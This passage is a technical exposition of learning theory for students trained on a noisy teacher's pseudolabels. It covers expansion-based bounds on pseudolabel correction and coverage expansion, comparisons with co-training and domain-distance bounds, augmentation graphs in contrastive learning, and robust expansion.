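- The student-generated subsets of Good satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (Bad, Good).
- The threshold q is less than ¾(1 − 2α).
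- The student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent on a share of at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the inputs.

**Theorem (pseudolabel correction).** Under these conditions, the student's error on the class's labelled inputs is at most

D + α(1 − 3c/2) + (2α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ.

With α = 10% and c = 0.8, the threshold q must be below 60%, and the student may disagree with the teacher or be inconsistent on up to 28.5% of inputs. If D is 10% and ρ is 2%, the bound on the student's error is 8.5%, so the student is more accurate than the teacher.

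The theorem does not assume a particular training method for the student. Lang and colleagues also prove a bound for inputs that the teacher leaves unlabelled. They prove versions of both bounds that require the student to predict the same label for an input and most of its neighbours, instead of all of them.

The published proof derives a sharper bound and then simplifies it. A shorter route leads directly to the theorem.

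1. **The student's reliable answers are numerous enough to expand.** Let V be the subset of Good on which the student is right and consistent, and let v be its share of Good. On every other input in Good, the student either disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent. The third condition limits how many such inputs there can be, and together with the limit on q it implies v > q. (At the corresponding step, the May 2024 proof multiplies by 1 − α where it should divide, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

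2. **Correct answers spread to the teacher's mistakes.** By expansion, the neighbours of V cover more than a share cv of Bad. The student gives each of them the same label as its neighbour in V. That label is correct, because all these inputs belong to one class. The student therefore corrects more than a share cv of the teacher's mistakes.

3. **The student is right on most of Good.** Inputs in Good outside V have probability (1 − α)(1 − v), and the corrected mistakes have probability above αcv. Both groups count towards the limit in the third condition, so (1 − α)(1 − v) + αcv < (1 − α + 3cα)/4. The left side falls as v rises, and the two sides are equal at v = 3/4. So v exceeds 3/4, and the student corrects more than 3c/4 of the teacher's mistakes.

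4. **Each correction counts twice.** Let b be the share of Bad that the student corrects. The student's disagreements include these corrections, so its disagreements on Good, which are its errors there, have probability at most D − αb. Its errors on Bad have probability α(1 − b). The total is at most D + α − 2αb, and since b is above 3c/4, this is less than D + α(1 − 3c/2).

The last line has no ρ because, under the stated conditions, the inconsistency term is unnecessary, since the third condition already limits inconsistency. Without that term, the bound in the example falls from 8.5% to 8%. A student that is often inconsistent fails the third condition, so it still gets no guarantee.

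The argument also explains the numbers in the theorem. The limit in the third condition is chosen so that the student must be right and consistent on three quarters of Good. The value 3c/2 is twice the share of mistakes that those answers are guaranteed to correct.

### When the bound beats the teacher

Without any expansion, we still have the bound

student's error ≤ D + α.

This is the *triangle inequality*, which holds because wherever the student differs from the truth, either the student differs from the teacher or the teacher differs from the truth. The bound is never below α, so it cannot show correction. It is loose because a mistake the student corrects adds to both D and α, although the student makes no error there. Expansion removes this double count for the mistakes that the student is certain to correct.

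A natural test case is a fully consistent student with D = α. The ground truth itself disagrees with the teacher on exactly a share α of the inputs, so this student fits the pseudolabels as well as the ground truth does. The theorem then bounds its error by

α(2 − 3c/2),

which is below α only if c exceeds 2/3. The third condition adds a limit on the teacher, because a disagreement of α has to be small enough to qualify. At c = 2/3, the student qualifies only if α is at most 1/3. For a teacher that errs on 40% of a class, c would have to be at least 5/6.

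Part of this requirement comes from rounding. The theorem credits the student with three quarters of Good, but a student with low disagreement is right on more than that. The sharper bound of Lang and colleagues keeps the extra amount. For a fully consistent student it becomes

D + α − 2αc · (1 − α − D)/(1 − α − cα).

The fraction at the end is the smallest share of Good on which the student can be right, given its disagreement. The table compares the bounds for α = D = 10%.

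| Expansion from Good to Bad | Triangle inequality | Theorem | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 20% | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| c = 2/3 | 20% | 10% | 7.2% |
| c = 0.8 | 20% | 8% | 4.4% |
| c = 1 | 20% | 5% | 0% |

With the sharper bound, c only has to exceed (1 − α)/(2 − 3α), or about 0.53 for this teacher. The requirement approaches 1/2 as the teacher becomes more accurate.

These thresholds apply when D = α, but a student can disagree with the teacher less often than that. Suppose c = 0.5 and half of the teacher's mistakes have no correctly labelled neighbours. The student can copy the teacher on that half, correct the other half and make no errors on Good. It then disagrees with the teacher on only 5% of inputs, and both its actual error and the sharper bound are 5%, half of the teacher's error, even though c is below 2/3. In general, a consistent student that meets the theorem's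 conditions must disagree with the teacher on at least a fraction cα of inputs, and its guarantee improves as its disagreement approaches that minimum.

But training does not control D separately for each class. It lowers total disagreement, so a student can fit the pseudolabels very well for one class and badly for another, in which case improvement is guaranteed only on the first. Lang and colleagues treat the classes separately for this reason. The SentenceBERT student also improved clearly on only one class.

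### Comparison with the 2020 bound

To compare the two theories, Lang and colleagues restate the appendix version of the 2020 theorem in their own terms. In those terms, the theorem concerns expansion from Bad to Good, for the sets of mislabelled inputs on which some student is consistently wrong. The values of c and q in the two columns refer to different expansion conditions.

| | 2020 theorem, restated | 2024 theorem |
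|---|---|---|
| Sets that must expand | Consistent mistakes in Bad, towards Good | Consistent correct answers in Good, towards Bad |
| Required c | Above α/(1 − α) | Above 0 |
| Limit on disagreement or inconsistency | α + q(c(1 − α) − α) | (1 − α + 3cα)/4 |
| Bound on the student's error | D − α + 2qα + 2ρ | D + α − 3cα/2 + 2αρ/(1 − 2α) |

When the older theorem applies, it can be much stronger. Take α = D = 10% again, with a fully consistent student, and suppose that every relevant set holding more than a share q = 0.1 of Bad expands enough. The older bound is then 2%. The sharper 2024 bound would need expansion from Good to Bad with c of about 0.91 to give the same figure. The older bound is this low because the theorem shows that the student repeats at most a share q of the teacher's mistakes, however far c exceeds the required minimum.

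But the older theorem covers fewer students. With c = 0.5 from Bad to Good, it allows disagreement or inconsistency on at most 13.5% of inputs in this example, while the 2024 theorem allows more than 22.5% at the same error rate, whatever the value of c. If q is zero, the older theorem's limit is exactly α, so it gives no guarantee for a student that disagrees with the teacher even slightly more often than the ground truth does. A student trained on a finite sample will usually miss such an exact target by a little.

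The older theorem also requires more expansion when the teacher is worse. The minimum c is 0.11 for a teacher that errs on 10% of a class, but 0.5 for one that errs on a third. Lang and colleagues report that positive film reviews, with paraphrases as neighbours, fall short of this minimum, so the older theorem gives no guarantee for them. Their 2024 theorem has no minimum c, and its bound improves steadily as c grows. Inconsistency also raises this bound less than the older one whenever α is below 1/3. For α = 10%, each percentage point of inconsistency adds 0.25 points to the 2024 bound and 2 points to the older one.

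Wei and colleagues specify an objective, and their main theorem guarantees that any student that minimises it has low error. The guarantee depends only on the teacher's error, the expansion factor and the separation constant μ. But the 2024 bound contains D and ρ, so we can evaluate it only if we know how well a particular student fits the pseudolabels and how consistent it is. Measuring D also requires true labels, because the bound treats each class separately. The 2024 theorem is therefore better suited to explaining why a student corrected its teacher than to guaranteeing a student's accuracy in advance.

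Lang and colleagues object that the 2020 objective contains c, so one has to know c before training. This seems a minor problem. On the older scale, the objective weights inconsistency 2c/(c + 1) times as heavily as disagreement, and this ratio lies between 1.5 and 2 for every c above 3. Data that expand by a given factor also expand by any smaller one, so the theorem still applies with a low estimate of c, provided it is above 3, though the bound is weaker.

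## Inputs the teacher leaves unlabelled, and the return to co-training

The two-word review rule labels only about 6% of IMDb reviews, because most reviews contain neither "incredible" nor "horrible". It *abstains* on the rest. The student never trains on those reviews but still has to classify them. Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student correctly classified 85.8% of the unlabelled negative reviews and 74.9% of the unlabelled positive ones, averaged over five runs. The word-count student labelled every unlabelled review negative.

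Lang and colleagues use *coverage expansion* to mean good performance on inputs that the teacher left unlabelled. They explain this outcome by assuming that neighbourhoods expand. Coverage expansion can occur without clear pseudolabel correction. For example, on positive reviews, the SentenceBERT student had no clear advantage over the rule where the rule gave a label, but it correctly classified three quarters of those the rule left unlabelled.

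Abstention can also be deliberate. Practitioners who use a language model as the teacher often keep only its most confident labels. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022) found that discarding pseudolabels often improves the student. They compared each labelled example's pseudolabel with those of its 20 nearest neighbours in a pretrained model's representation, and kept the examples that agreed best. They used a validation set with true labels to choose how many to keep. On SemEval, where the task is to identify the relation between two entities in a sentence, this raised one student's accuracy from 72.0% to 91.1%. On AGNews text classification, it made almost no difference. Keeping fewer labels can make the remaining ones more accurate, but the student then has to generalise to a larger unlabelled region.

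### Why the earlier bounds do not help

*Importance weighting*, a standard way to handle a difference between training and test data, gives a training input more weight if it is more common in the test data. It cannot work here because the teacher is a fixed function, which either always labels a given input or never does. The labelled and unlabelled regions therefore do not overlap, and every labelled input would get zero weight.

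The bound that Lang and colleagues adapted from *Fast and Three-rious* covers unlabelled inputs, but it counts each one as an error. When the rule abstains, it gives each label a probability of 1/2, while the true probabilities are 1 and 0. These differences sum to 1, so the bound adds 1 for each unlabelled review. At 6% coverage, the bound on the student's overall error is therefore at least 94%, although random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

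The pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues assumes that the teacher labels everything. The direct way to adapt it is to count abstentions as mistakes. But the theorem requires the teacher to be wrong on less than a third of every class, so the teacher would have to label more than two thirds of every class, even if all its labels were correct. If it mislabels a share α of the inputs it labels, its coverage s must satisfy

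s(1 − α) > 2/3.

For α = 10%, this means coverage above 74%, and the two-word rule covers far less. The adapted theorem also gives a single bound for all inputs, so it cannot separate coverage expansion from pseudolabel correction.

Cai and colleagues' theorem for domain adaptation allows regions that do not overlap, but it applies only to students trained under a consistency constraint.

### A bound for the unlabelled region

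Take one class, with its labelled inputs divided into Good and Bad as before, and let Unlabelled be the rest of the class. Let D again be the share of labelled inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and let ρ_U be the share of Unlabelled on which the student is inconsistent. The theorem has three conditions besides 0 < α < 1/2:

- The sets of unlabelled inputs on which some student is consistently wrong satisfy (c, q)-expansion, as defined in the previous section, on (Good, Unlabelled).
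- The sets of unlabelled inputs on which some student is consistently right satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (Bad, Unlabelled).
- The student fits the teacher's labels well and is mostly consistent, so that D + ρ_U < c(1 − q − α).

**Theorem (coverage expansion).** Under these conditions, the student's error on Unlabelled is at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ_U + max{ q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)) }.

Coverage does not appear in the bound, so the theorem can apply whether the teacher labels 6% of a class or 60%. But having fewer labelled examples may make it harder to train a student with a low D on new inputs.

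The proof counts the disagreements that the student's answers on Unlabelled force it to have with the teacher. Suppose the student is consistently wrong on a share u of Unlabelled and consistently right on a share v. The neighbours of its wrong answers cover at least cu of Good. The student gives these neighbours the same wrong labels, but the teacher labelled them correctly, so the two disagree. The neighbours of its right answers cover at least cv of Bad, where the student is right and the teacher is wrong, so they disagree there too. Together,

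D ≥ c(1 − α)u + cαv.

Since u + v = 1 − ρ_U, we can eliminate v and solve for u:

u ≤ (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α)) + (α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ_U.

Counting every inconsistent input as an error adds another ρ_U and gives the bound. This calculation requires both u and v to exceed q. If u is at most q, the error is at most q + ρ_U, which is also within the bound.

The remaining case is a student that is consistently right on almost no inputs. Its wrong answers alone would make it disagree with the teacher on at least c(1 − α)(1 − q − ρ_U) of the labelled inputs. The third condition rules this out as long as c is at most 1, which the proof assumes.

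The word-count student copied the rule and labelled all other reviews negative. A student that does this gets no guarantee on positive reviews, for much the same reason that an exact copy gets none for pseudolabel correction. The student has D = 0, but either its consistent mistakes do not expand into Good or it is too inconsistent on Unlabelled to meet the third condition.

### Why expansion towards wrong labels helps

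The theorem requires unlabelled inputs to have wrongly labelled neighbours because even a perfect student disagrees with the teacher on all of Bad, a share α of the labelled inputs. Expansion towards Bad lets the proof attribute part of D to the student's correct answers, so only the remainder can come from its mistakes.

Lang and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem that requires expansion only from Unlabelled to Good. Its bound is

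ρ_U + max{ q, D/(c(1 − α)) }.

This version places no limit on D, but it treats all disagreement as possible evidence of mistakes. For a teacher with α = 0.2 and data with c = 1, even the ground truth gets an error bound of 25%. The theorem with both kinds of expansion gives the ground truth a bound of zero if q is zero.

The table compares the two bounds for a fully consistent student with α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, assuming q is small enough to ignore.

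| c | Expansion to Good only | Expansion to Good and Bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 36.1% | 14.8% |
| 0.8 | 40.6% | 20.8% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 53.3% |

The stronger theorem's bound is at least as good as the other's when the student is fully consistent and meets the theorem's third condition. But both bounds weaken quickly as c falls. At c = 0.5, neither guarantees better performance than random guessing between two labels.

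Unlabelled inputs need not expand equally towards Good and Bad. In the general version of the theorem, c₁ is the expansion factor towards Good and c₂ the factor towards Bad. For a fully consistent student, the second term in the maximum becomes

(D − c₂α)/(c₁(1 − α) − c₂α),

provided the denominator is positive. Setting c₂ to zero gives the weaker theorem's term, D/(c₁(1 − α)). Any expansion towards Bad therefore improves on the weaker bound for a student that qualifies.

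### Two views as a neighbourhood

In the 1998 analysis of co-training, a teacher that sees link text can label pages for a student that sees only page text, and the two kinds of text are independent given the label. Lang and colleagues show that their theorem covers this case if two inputs are defined as neighbours when the part the student sees is identical. Two pages are then neighbours if they have the same text, even if different links point to them.

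With this choice, every student is fully consistent without special training. A student cannot distinguish between neighbours, so it must give them the same label, and ρ_U = 0. Neighbours also share a true label, because each view alone determines it.

The expansion then follows from independence. Among course pages, link text and page text are independent, and link text alone determines whether a page belongs to Good, Bad or Unlabelled. The page texts that the student mislabels are therefore equally common in all three groups. If they make up 10% of Unlabelled, they also make up 10% of Good. The neighbours of the student's unlabelled mistakes are exactly the pages in Good with those texts, so the expansion factor is 1.

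The same argument applies to the student's right answers and their neighbours in Bad. It works for sets of any size, so q = 0. Strictly, the definition requires the neighbours to cover more than c times the original share, and here they cover exactly c times that share. The result still holds because the proof only needs them to cover at least c times the original share.

Substituting c = 1, q = 0 and ρ_U = 0 into the theorem gives

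error on Unlabelled ≤ (D − α)/(1 − 2α).

For α = 0.2 and D = 0.26, the bound is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. We can check this by counting disagreements. A student that is wrong on 10% of page texts disagrees with the teacher on 10% of Good, which is 8% of the labelled pages. It is right on 90% of Bad, which adds 18%. The total is 26%, which equals D.

The sharper bound for pseudolabel correction in the previous section reduces to the same formula when c = 1. This makes sense because, under independence, the student has the same error rate on labelled and unlabelled pages of a class. The formula is exact for two classes but only an upper bound for more, because the student may then replace one wrong label with another.

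Blum and Mitchell stated the result using an error measure that combines the two classes, and Lang and colleagues rephrased it for each class separately. The newer theorem is more general because it allows dependent views, some small sets that do not expand, and students that are sometimes inconsistent.

Suppose seminar pages make up 20% of the unlabelled course pages but only 10% of the correctly labelled ones. Link text and page text are then dependent. If a student is wrong on exactly the seminar pages, its set of mistakes expands towards Good by a factor of only 0.5. The theorem can still apply, but with a weaker bound.

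However, the 1998 theorem covers some teachers that the newer one does not, such as the "syllabus" teacher, which mislabels two thirds of course pages. Lang and colleagues require α below one half in each class. When α is above one half for a class, a student that agrees more with the teacher on that class is wrong more often, so low disagreement cannot guarantee low error. The combined error measure of 1998 avoids this problem.

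### Comparison with a distance between domains

Coverage expansion is a form of domain adaptation if we treat the labelled region as the source domain and the unlabelled region as the target. Lang and colleagues compare their assumptions with the *FΔF distance*, an older measure of how far apart two domains are, which they attribute to Ben-David and colleagues (2006). For any two classifiers in the hypothesis class F, we find how often they disagree in the source and how often in the target. The distance is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers in F, although some papers multiply it by two.

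If the ground truth belongs to F, we can use it as one classifier in the pair, and the gap is then the difference between the other classifier's error rates in the two domains. A small distance therefore means that no classifier in F can be much worse on the target than on the source. Like expansion, this condition can hold for domains that do not overlap, because it compares the probabilities of sets of mistakes instead of those of individual inputs.

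Expansion gives a similar guarantee in one direction. If a student is consistently wrong on a share u of Unlabelled, with u above q, it must be wrong on a share of Good greater than cu. With c = 0.9, a student that is wrong on 5% of Good can be consistently wrong on at most about 5.6% of Unlabelled, or q if q is larger. Lang and colleagues suggest, "in an imprecise sense", that the FΔF distance is small when the data expand well and every classifier in F is consistent.

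The two conditions differ in how they treat inconsistent students. The word-count student was wrong on 32.9% of the labelled positive reviews and all of the unlabelled ones. If the ground truth belongs to F, the distance for word-count classifiers within the positive class is therefore at least 67 percentage points. One such classifier makes the distance large and so weakens the guarantee for every other classifier in F. The expansion theorem instead requires only that a student's consistent mistakes expand. An inconsistent student may fail to qualify without affecting the guarantee for the others.

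The distance also does not account for wrong labels in the source. It bounds the student's target error using the student's true source error, which is unknown when the only labels come from an imperfect teacher. Lang and colleagues' bound instead uses the student's disagreement with the teacher and accounts for the teacher's error rate α.

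## Weighted neighbour graphs and robust expansion

The expansion theorems so far count every neighbour equally, however weak its connection to the input. This is safe if the student gives an input and all its neighbours the same label. If the student can label a few neighbours differently, those few may be the ones that made the neighbourhood look large.

Suppose a set U contains 76 equally likely reviews that together make up 1% of a class. All of them are neighbours of a shared core, which holds 2% of the class and includes U itself. Each review in U also has private neighbours, about 0.105% of the class, that no other member of U has. These private neighbours total 8% of the class, so the neighbourhood of U holds 10%, ten times as much as U. But a random neighbour of any review in U comes from the core 95% of the time. A student can therefore mislabel the whole core, label all the private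 neighbours correctly, and still agree with 95% of each review's neighbours. Its mistakes then cover only 2% of the class, although plain expansion suggests they would cover 10%.

### The augmentation graph

One remedy is to weight each connection by its probability. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, did this to analyse *contrastive learning*. This kind of training gives two augmented versions of the same image similar feature vectors, and versions of unrelated images dissimilar ones. Their *augmentation graph* has a vertex for every augmented image, and its edge weights are

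w(x, x′) = the average of A(x | z) · A(x′ | z) over natural images z,

where A(x | z) is the probability that augmentation turns z into x. The weight is thus the chance of getting x and x′ by picking a random image and augmenting it twice. A very unlikely crop adds almost nothing to it.

The new condition uses conductance, the share of a set's edge weight that leads out of it. When the whole graph is divided into j parts, one part has the highest conductance, and φ_j is the lowest value this maximum can take across all such divisions. If the data consist of two breeds of dog and two of cat, φ₄ is close to zero, because dividing the graph by breed cuts very little weight. Any division into five parts must split a breed, so φ₅ is much larger if each breed is well connected. In general, HaoChen and colleagues assume that φ_{m+1} is not too small, which means that the data form at most m clusters.

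With m = 1, this matches the conductance form of the 2004 co-training condition. When we divide a graph in two, the smaller part has the higher conductance, so φ₂ is the lowest conductance of any set with at most half of the edge weight.

The graph also relates this condition to the older assumption of independent views. Two crops of one photograph are not independent given its class. But if we keep moving from each augmented image to a random neighbour, the image we reach after enough steps is nearly independent of the starting image given the class, provided that the walk mixes within the class before it moves to another. HaoChen and colleagues describe their assumption as roughly equivalent to this independence after many steps.

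### From clusters to eigenvectors

The number of clusters in the graph can be read from the eigenvalues of a matrix. Let w(x) be the total edge weight at x, and let Ā be the matrix with entries w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)), whose largest eigenvalue is 1. If the graph consists of m unconnected groups, each connected internally, exactly m eigenvalues equal 1, and their eigenvectors identify the groups. Adding a few light edges between groups keeps these m eigenvalues close to 1. Cheeger's inequality, which relates eigenvalues to conductance, guarantees that the 2m-th largest eigenvalue is below 1 by at least a constant times φ²_{m+1}/log m.

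Nobody could store a matrix with a row for every possible image. HaoChen and colleagues show that a network f can learn its leading eigenvectors, up to a linear change of coordinates, by minimising

−2 · average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))².

Here x and x⁺ are versions of the same image, and x and x⁻ are versions of two independently drawn images. The loss comes from approximating Ā by a matrix whose entries are √(w(x)w(x′)) · f(x)·f(x′). Expanding the total squared error of this approximation gives the two averages above plus a constant.

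Their main theorem concerns a linear classifier on these features. Let δ be the error rate of the best attempt to predict an image's class from one augmented version. With k features, where k is at least twice the number of classes, the linear classifier's error is at most of order

δ/φ²_j, where j is k/2 rounded down,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With four breeds, ten features are enough for the bound to use φ₅. For small amounts of Gaussian noise as the augmentation, φ_{m+1} grows at least in proportion to the noise and to the smallest Cheeger constant of the m groups. Doubling the noise can therefore reduce the bound by a factor of four, as long as δ does not rise.

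A class may now consist of several unconnected groups, which the theorem for learning without labels did not allow. Contrastive features can represent two groups of dogs separately, and the linear classifier then learns from labelled examples that both are dogs. These labels are correct, however, so the theorem does not cover learning from a teacher that makes mistakes.

### Connections across domains

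Contrastive features also help when the labelled images come from one domain and the test images from another. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain this by comparing the weights of connections between different kinds of image. A clock photograph can connect to a clock sketch (same class, different domain), a butterfly photograph (same domain, different class) or a butterfly sketch (both different). Their condition is that each of the first two connections outweighs the third.

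A graph with one vertex for each of the four kinds shows why. Suppose the edge weights, up to scale, are 10 from a kind to itself, 3 between kinds that share only a class, 4 between kinds that share only a domain, and 1 between kinds that share neither. This graph has four eigenvectors.

| Pattern in the eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 10 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 18 |
| Sketches against photographs | 10 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 10 |
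| Clocks against butterflies | 10 + 3 − 4 − 1 = 8 |
| Clock sketches and butterfly photographs against the rest | 10 + 1 − 3 − 4 = 4 |

A representation with three features keeps the first three patterns. Only the third separates clocks from butterflies, and it does so in the same way for sketches and photographs, so a regularised linear classifier trained on labelled sketches also labels the photographs correctly. If we swap the weights 3 and 1, the last two eigenvalues change places. The representation keeps the mixed pattern instead, which also separates the sketches perfectly but has the opposite sign on photographs, so the classifier mislabels every photograph.

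Shen and colleagues prove a more general result for a *stochastic block model*, a random graph in which the chance of an edge depends only on the kinds of the two nodes it joins. They also estimate the connections in real images from Living-17, one of the BREEDS tasks, and DomainNet, which contains several visual styles, including photographs and sketches. To do this, they train classifiers to distinguish augmented images of two kinds. A high error suggests that the two kinds overlap after augmentation.

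| Average error when telling apart | Living-17 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, different domain | 36.6% | 27.4% |
| Same domain, different class | 21.4% | 32.9% |
| Both different | 19.6% | 25.1% |

The order fits the condition on both datasets, though the smallest gaps are only about two percentage points and the errors measure edge weight only indirectly. On DomainNet, ratios of the estimated connections explained much of the variation in target accuracy (R² = 0.78). Shen and colleagues also pretrained on subsets of images chosen to make the connections less favourable, and target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size. This result is stronger evidence than the correlation because it comes from changing the connections.

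The domains could stay separate in feature space. On DomainNet, a classifier could tell domains apart with about 8% error from contrastive features, compared with 14% from the features of DANN, which tries to make domains indistinguishable.

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, prove transfer without a block model. Their data form well-connected groups, and each target group has a matching source group of the same class. They compare three shares of edge weight:

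- Let a be the largest share that any input sends outside its own group.
- Let b be the smallest share that any target input sends to its matching source group.
- Let e be the largest share that any target input sends to a source group of another class.

The condition, called *relative expansion*, is that b is at least 8e and at least 8a², though 8 is just one constant that works. If a is 2%, a target input may need to send only 0.32% of its weight to the matching source group, provided that it sends no more than 0.04% to any wrong group. The comparison between b and e concerns only edges that cross domains. In an extension, HaoChen and colleagues relax the requirement that every input meet these limits.

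Shen and colleagues contrast this with the theory of Cai and colleagues, which in effect requires same-class connections across domains to outweigh connections between classes within a domain. With photographs and sketches of dogs and cats, for example, we can train a classifier to tell dogs from cats on photographs and test it on sketches, or train it to tell photographs from sketches on dogs and test it on cats. Shen and colleagues observed transfer in both tasks. Cai and colleagues' requirement can hold for only one of the tasks, because the two reverse the roles of class and domain. Relative expansion can hold for both, since it compares a dog photograph's connection to dog sketches with its connection to cat sketches.

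### How many labels a good graph saves

These results show that a good linear classifier exists on the learned features. Oberman (2026), in *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization*, gives a guarantee in terms of the number of labels. The method takes a fixed sample of inputs, of which a random n have correct labels, and assigns each input a score for every class. It minimises the loss on the labelled inputs plus a penalty on score differences between neighbours, weighted by the augmentation graph. The expected error on the unlabelled inputs in the sample is then at most

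C/n + R,

where R is proportional to the edge weight that crosses class boundaries. Without a graph, the usual dependence on the number of labels is 1/√n. Doubling n halves the first term here, whereas it would reduce a 1/√n term by only 29%.

The faster rate comes from stability. With a fixed penalty, removing one label changes the fitted score at that input by an amount of order 1/n. Oberman takes this argument from a 2007 paper by Johnson and Zhang and applies it to the augmentation graph. R also includes a contribution from neighbours of the same class whose total edge weights differ, so it can be nonzero even when augmentations never mix classes, contrary to Oberman's description.

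The constant C grows with the number of connected single-class pieces in the graph, and the fast rate requires these pieces to be similar in size. The graph connects sampled inputs, which are rarely neighbours. If most inputs have no neighbours in the sample, there are nearly as many pieces as inputs, and the bound becomes uninformative. The result also assumes correct labels at randomly chosen inputs, so it does not cover a teacher whose mistakes all fall in one region, where smoothing the scores could spread the wrong label.

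### Robust neighbourhoods

Contrastive training suggests that a realistic student agrees with most of an input's neighbours by weight, but not necessarily with all of them. In *Beyond Separability*, one part of the training loss is the average squared distance between the features of positive pairs. Light edges hardly affect this average, so training can leave the features of their endpoints far apart, and a classifier built on those features may label the endpoints differently.

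Lang and colleagues define expansion for students of this kind. Their graph has a vertex for every input, and two neighbours x and x′ share an edge of weight P(x) · P(x′). Common neighbours therefore count for more than rare ones, and augmentation probabilities play no part. Write w(V, U) for the total weight between sets V and U. For a small share η (no longer the Cheeger constant), the *η-robust neighbourhood size* of U in A is

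P_{1−η}(U, A) = the smallest P(V | A) among sets V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U).

We may ignore edges carrying up to a share η of U's edge weight, and we choose them to make the remaining neighbourhood in A as small as possible.

For the 76 reviews, let A be the whole class and η = 5%. Each core review connects to all of U, while each private neighbour connects to only one member of U, so it is best to drop the private neighbours first. The core receives exactly 95% of U's edge weight, so we can drop every private neighbour. The robust neighbourhood is then the core, which holds 2% of the class, and the growth factor falls from 10 to 2. With η = 1%, we can drop only a fifth of the private neighbours, so the robust neighbourhood still holds 8.4% of the class.

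Conductance would not reveal the problem in this example, because about 52% of U's edge weight leads out of U. Almost all of that weight lands on the other half of the core. Robust expansion also accounts for how widely the weight spreads.

A family of subsets of B satisfies *(c, q, η)-robust expansion* on (A, B) if every member U with P(U | B) > q has

P_{1−η}(U, A) > c · P(U | B).

With η = 0, this is the earlier definition.

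### Students that agree with most neighbours

A student is *η-robust* at an input if it labels a random neighbour differently from the input with probability at most η. If this holds at every input in U, then edges between inputs that the student labels differently carry at most a fraction η of the weight at each member of U, and so at most a fraction η of U's total weight. The inputs that U reaches through the other edges therefore qualify as a set V in the definition above, so they cover at least P_{1−η}(U, A) of A. Each of these inputs has the same label as some neighbour in U.

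This is enough for the earlier proofs to carry correct answers from Good to Bad, or mistakes from Unlabelled to Good. Lang and colleagues conclude that both of their theorems still hold if robust expansion replaces expansion and the share of inputs that are not η-robust replaces the share that are inconsistent. The sets that have to expand now consist of inputs where the student is η-robust and right, or η-robust and wrong. The same substitution extends their restatement of the 2020 theorem.

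The average disagreement between neighbours limits the share of non-robust inputs. Let γ be the probability that the student gives different labels to a random input and a random neighbour of it. *Markov's inequality* states that a non-negative quantity with average γ can exceed η on at most a share γ/η of inputs. If γ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, at most 0.02/0.1 = 20% of inputs are not η-robust. If more than 20% of inputs each had a different label from more than 10% of their neighbours, the average disagreement would be above 2%.

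Under the strict definition, one differently labelled neighbour makes the student inconsistent at an input. The same student could therefore be inconsistent at every input and get no guarantee, even though it agrees with 98% of neighbours on average. Differently labelled neighbours of this kind are known as *adversarial examples*, and *adversarial training* tries to remove them by penalising the worst one found near each input. Lang and colleagues note that students correct their teachers without adversarial training, and a theory that required strict consistency would be of little use for these students.

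### What the stronger condition costs

A robust neighbourhood is never larger than the ordinary one, so data that expand well may have little or no robust expansion. The loss can be severe when expansion runs from Good to Bad, because η is a share of all of U's edge weight, including the weight that stays within Good, while the neighbourhood size counts only inputs in Bad. If at most a share η of U's edge weight reaches Bad, we can ignore all the weight that does, and the robust neighbourhood in Bad has size zero.

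Suppose the teacher labels a whole class and mislabels 10% of it. Every relevant set in Good reaches an equal share of Bad, so c = 1 without robustness. Each of these sets has 10% of its edge weight going to Bad, spread evenly over its neighbours there. Ignoring a share η of the total weight removes a fraction η/0.1 of those neighbours, so the robust expansion factor is 1 − 10η. The table compares this factor with the limit on non-robust inputs from Markov's inequality.

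| η | Robust expansion factor | Non-robust inputs if γ = 0.2% | Non-robust inputs if γ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | at most 20% | no limit |
| 2% | 0.8 | at most 10% | no limit |
| 5% | 0.5 | at most 4% | at most 40% |
| 10% | 0 | at most 2% | at most 20% |

Raising η reduces the number of inputs that count as non-robust but weakens expansion. For γ = 0.2%, η = 2% is a workable compromise. A student that disagrees with the teacher on 10% of inputs then meets the theorem's conditions if q is below 60%. Without the unnecessary inconsistency term, the bound on the student's error is 8%, so the student improves on the teacher.

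For γ = 2%, none of these values of η guarantees an improvement. At η = 5%, up to 40% of inputs may be non-robust, but the theorem allows disagreement or non-robustness on at most 26.25%. At η = 10%, there is no expansion left. Markov's inequality bounds the worst-case distribution of disagreements, so a direct measurement might show that far fewer inputs are non-robust. If the disagreements are concentrated on a few inputs, the student may still satisfy the theorem's condition at a small η.

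## Testing expansion on real data

A training sample rarely contains neighbouring inputs, so it cannot show directly whether the population expands. Even a complete neighbour graph would have too many sets to check, since a hundred inputs have about 10³⁰ subsets. Lang and colleagues cite a 1981 result that deciding exactly whether every subset expands is *coNP-complete*. A single set that fails to expand refutes the condition and is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly confirm, in every case, that no such set exists.

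Two groups have dealt with the missing neighbours by generating them, one with an image generator and the other with paraphrases.

### Searching an image generator

Wei and colleagues replaced photographs with images from BigGAN, a neural network that turns a random vector into a realistic image of a chosen kind. The generator defines the whole population, so a search for neighbours can cover all of it. They grouped the images into ten broad classes, such as dogs, birds and trucks, and trained a classifier on 1,000 images per class. The classifier mislabelled 6.26% of new images, and they wanted to measure the size of the neighbourhood of those mistakes.

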